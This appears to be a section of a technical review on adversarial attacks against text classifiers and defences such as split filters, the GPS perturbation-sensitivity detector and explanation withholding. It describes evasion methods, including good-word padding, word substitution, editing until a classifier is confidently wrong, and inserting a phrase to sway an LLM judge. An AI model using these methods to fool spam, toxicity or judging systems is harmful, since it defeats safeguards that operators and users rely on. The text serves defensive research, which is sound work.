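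| Filter | Recall, no words added | Recall, 500 words added | Attacked spam caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by type of word | 96.3% | 92.7% | 89% |
| Split in half | 97.2% | 67.3% | 37% |
| Split by projection | 93.8% | 60.7% | 28% |
| Split by subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% | 16% |
| Logistic regression, unsplit | 98.6% | 56.7% | 15% |
| Support vector machine, unsplit | 98.4% | 53.1% | 8% |
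| Naive Bayes, unsplit | 98.4% | 50.0% | 2% |

Sorting words by type was by far the best defence, though it slightly reduced recall on ordinary spam. Ignoring the legitimate words would also stop the attack, but a logistic regression that saw only spammy words never caught more than 72 percent of spam. The filter that cut each message in half was easy to defeat. Its recall fell from 67 to 51 percent when Jorgensen and colleagues scattered good words throughout the message instead of adding them at the end. Scattering did not affect the filter that sorted words by type, because that filter ignores their position.

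About nine in ten of the added words had no effect in these tests, because each filter used only 500 words. In a harsher test, the spammer knew which words the filter used and added all the good ones to every spam message. The best filter caught 74 percent of the spam, but 23 percent of the messages it blocked were legitimate. The three unsplit filters caught less than 6 percent of the spam. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated in practice.

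Retraining on attacked messages also helped, but only because the good words in the training and test messages came from the same list. The main advantage of splitting over retraining is that it doesn't require knowing the spammer's words in advance.

The method suits labels that apply to a whole text if they apply to any part of it. One threat makes a comment toxic, whatever surrounds it, but one sentence of praise doesn't make a review positive. The method would also make the opposite attack easier, because someone who wanted a filter to block a legitimate message would need to make only one part look like spam.

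### Detecting altered texts by masking words

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and flags texts that someone may have altered. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, look for texts that the classifier represents in an unstable way. They rank the words by the size of their gradients and mask the top 20, one at a time. The sensitivity of word $k$ is

$$s_k = 1-\cos\big(e(T),\,e(T_{-k})\big),$$

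where $e(T)$ is the average of the vectors in the classifier's final layer and $T_{-k}$ is the text with word $k$ masked. In an example from the extended version of the paper (2025), an attack changes "awful" to "terrible" in "The film was severely awful". The sensitivity of "awful" was 0.014, and that of "terrible" was 0.028. A small recurrent network receives the gradient size and sensitivity of each masked word, in order, and decides whether the text is an attack.

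Tuck and Verma tested the detector on 18 combinations of three datasets, two classifiers and three attacks. Two attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, replace words, and the third, DeepWordBug, misspells them. Half of the test texts were successful attacks and the rest were ordinary. The detector's accuracy averaged 88.5 percent and ranged from 75.5 to 96.8 percent. The abstract's figure of over 85 percent is correct for the average, but accuracy was below 85 percent in five of the six combinations with BERT-Attack.

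Average sensitivity was 1.93 times as high in attacked texts as in ordinary ones when the researchers masked the words with the largest gradients, and 1.88 times as high when they masked random words. The instability therefore affects the whole text more than the paper's emphasis on altered words suggests. But the detector's accuracy fell to 77.5 percent with random words, so choosing words by their gradients did help.

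They may have helped partly by revealing how confident the classifier was. With two labels, the gradient of the loss that Tuck and Verma used is

$$\nabla \ell = -(1-p)\,\nabla m,$$

where $p$ is the classifier's confidence in its chosen label and $m$ is that label's log-odds. Other things equal, a text classified with 0.55 confidence has gradients 45 times as large as one classified with 0.99. Attacks such as TextFooler stop once the label changes, which often leaves the classifier barely convinced. A detector that used only confidence might therefore catch many of the same texts, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

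An attacker who knows about the detector could keep editing until the classifier is confident in the wrong label. Neither version of the paper tests such an attacker or inserted phrases. Some insertions cause very confident errors, as with the notes that Yao and colleagues inserted into news articles. Detection can also fail on unfamiliar attacks. A detector trained only on misspellings had an F1 score of 0.94 on misspellings but 0.65 on BERT-Attack.

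*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues that a related detector, which masks words and has a language model fill the gaps, would be hard to evade. An attack must survive this refilling, which the model bases on what normal text looks like. The detector should work well against "zoning tapping fiennes", but may work less well against a fluent phrase such as "promised a captivating thriller", which already looks like normal text.

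False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in a test where half the texts are attacks. If 10 of 1,000 texts were attacks and the detector classified 88.5 percent of each kind correctly, it would flag about 9 attacks and 114 ordinary texts.

Cleaning a text can do more damage than flagging it. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to remove suspected edits before GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, classified the text. This cut one attack's success rate from 56 to 41 percent on film-review snippets. In one example the cleaner correctly deleted an inserted "unfortunately" from the end of a favourable review. In another it changed "I hate the movie" to "I love the movie" because the rest of the review was positive. Cleaning could change a real reviewer's verdict in the same way if their feelings were mixed. Guan and colleagues reported measures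 only for attacked texts, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

### Should operators withhold explanations?

An explanation that helps an honest user understand a decision can also help an attacker change it. The clearest case is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have led to a different result. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of telling a rejected loan applicant that a higher income would have led to approval. For a text classifier, the equivalent would be telling the user which words to add or remove.

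The best evidence for withholding lists of cue words is the hotel-review experiment of Arora and colleagues, in which such a list helped people flip labels on new reviews. But the researchers made the list from BERT's predictions for 13,700 reviews, and anyone who could obtain those predictions could have made it too, without an explanation from the operator. Hiding the scores wouldn't prevent this, because a student model can learn from labels alone. Limiting each account to 100 texts a day would slow the attack, since one account would need 137 days to collect the predictions, but an attacker with 137 accounts could still collect them in a day.

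An attacker with suitable data may not need to query the classifier. Running the discovery stages of *UNMASK* on MNLI cost less than $3 in fees. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran them on a dataset of preferred and rejected answers from language models. Among the maths answers, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 for the preferred answer. They didn't test whether inserting the phrase would sway a judge, but an attacker could easily test this.

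Secrecy is a weak substitute for a robust classifier. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) applies Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if attackers know how it works. The study therefore tests its detector against such attackers, including one who uses explanations to choose which words to alter. An operator can follow the principle without publishing a list of cue words, because it concerns how to design and test a system.

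Withholding every explanation would also make it harder for users to contest mistakes and for outside auditors to find them. A reasonable compromise is to give auditors the full list and show users only the important words in their own texts. In the hotel experiment, highlights from LIME and integrated gradients did little or nothing to help people with new reviews. A program could still build a list from the highlights in many texts, so the operator would need to limit how many explanations each user can collect.
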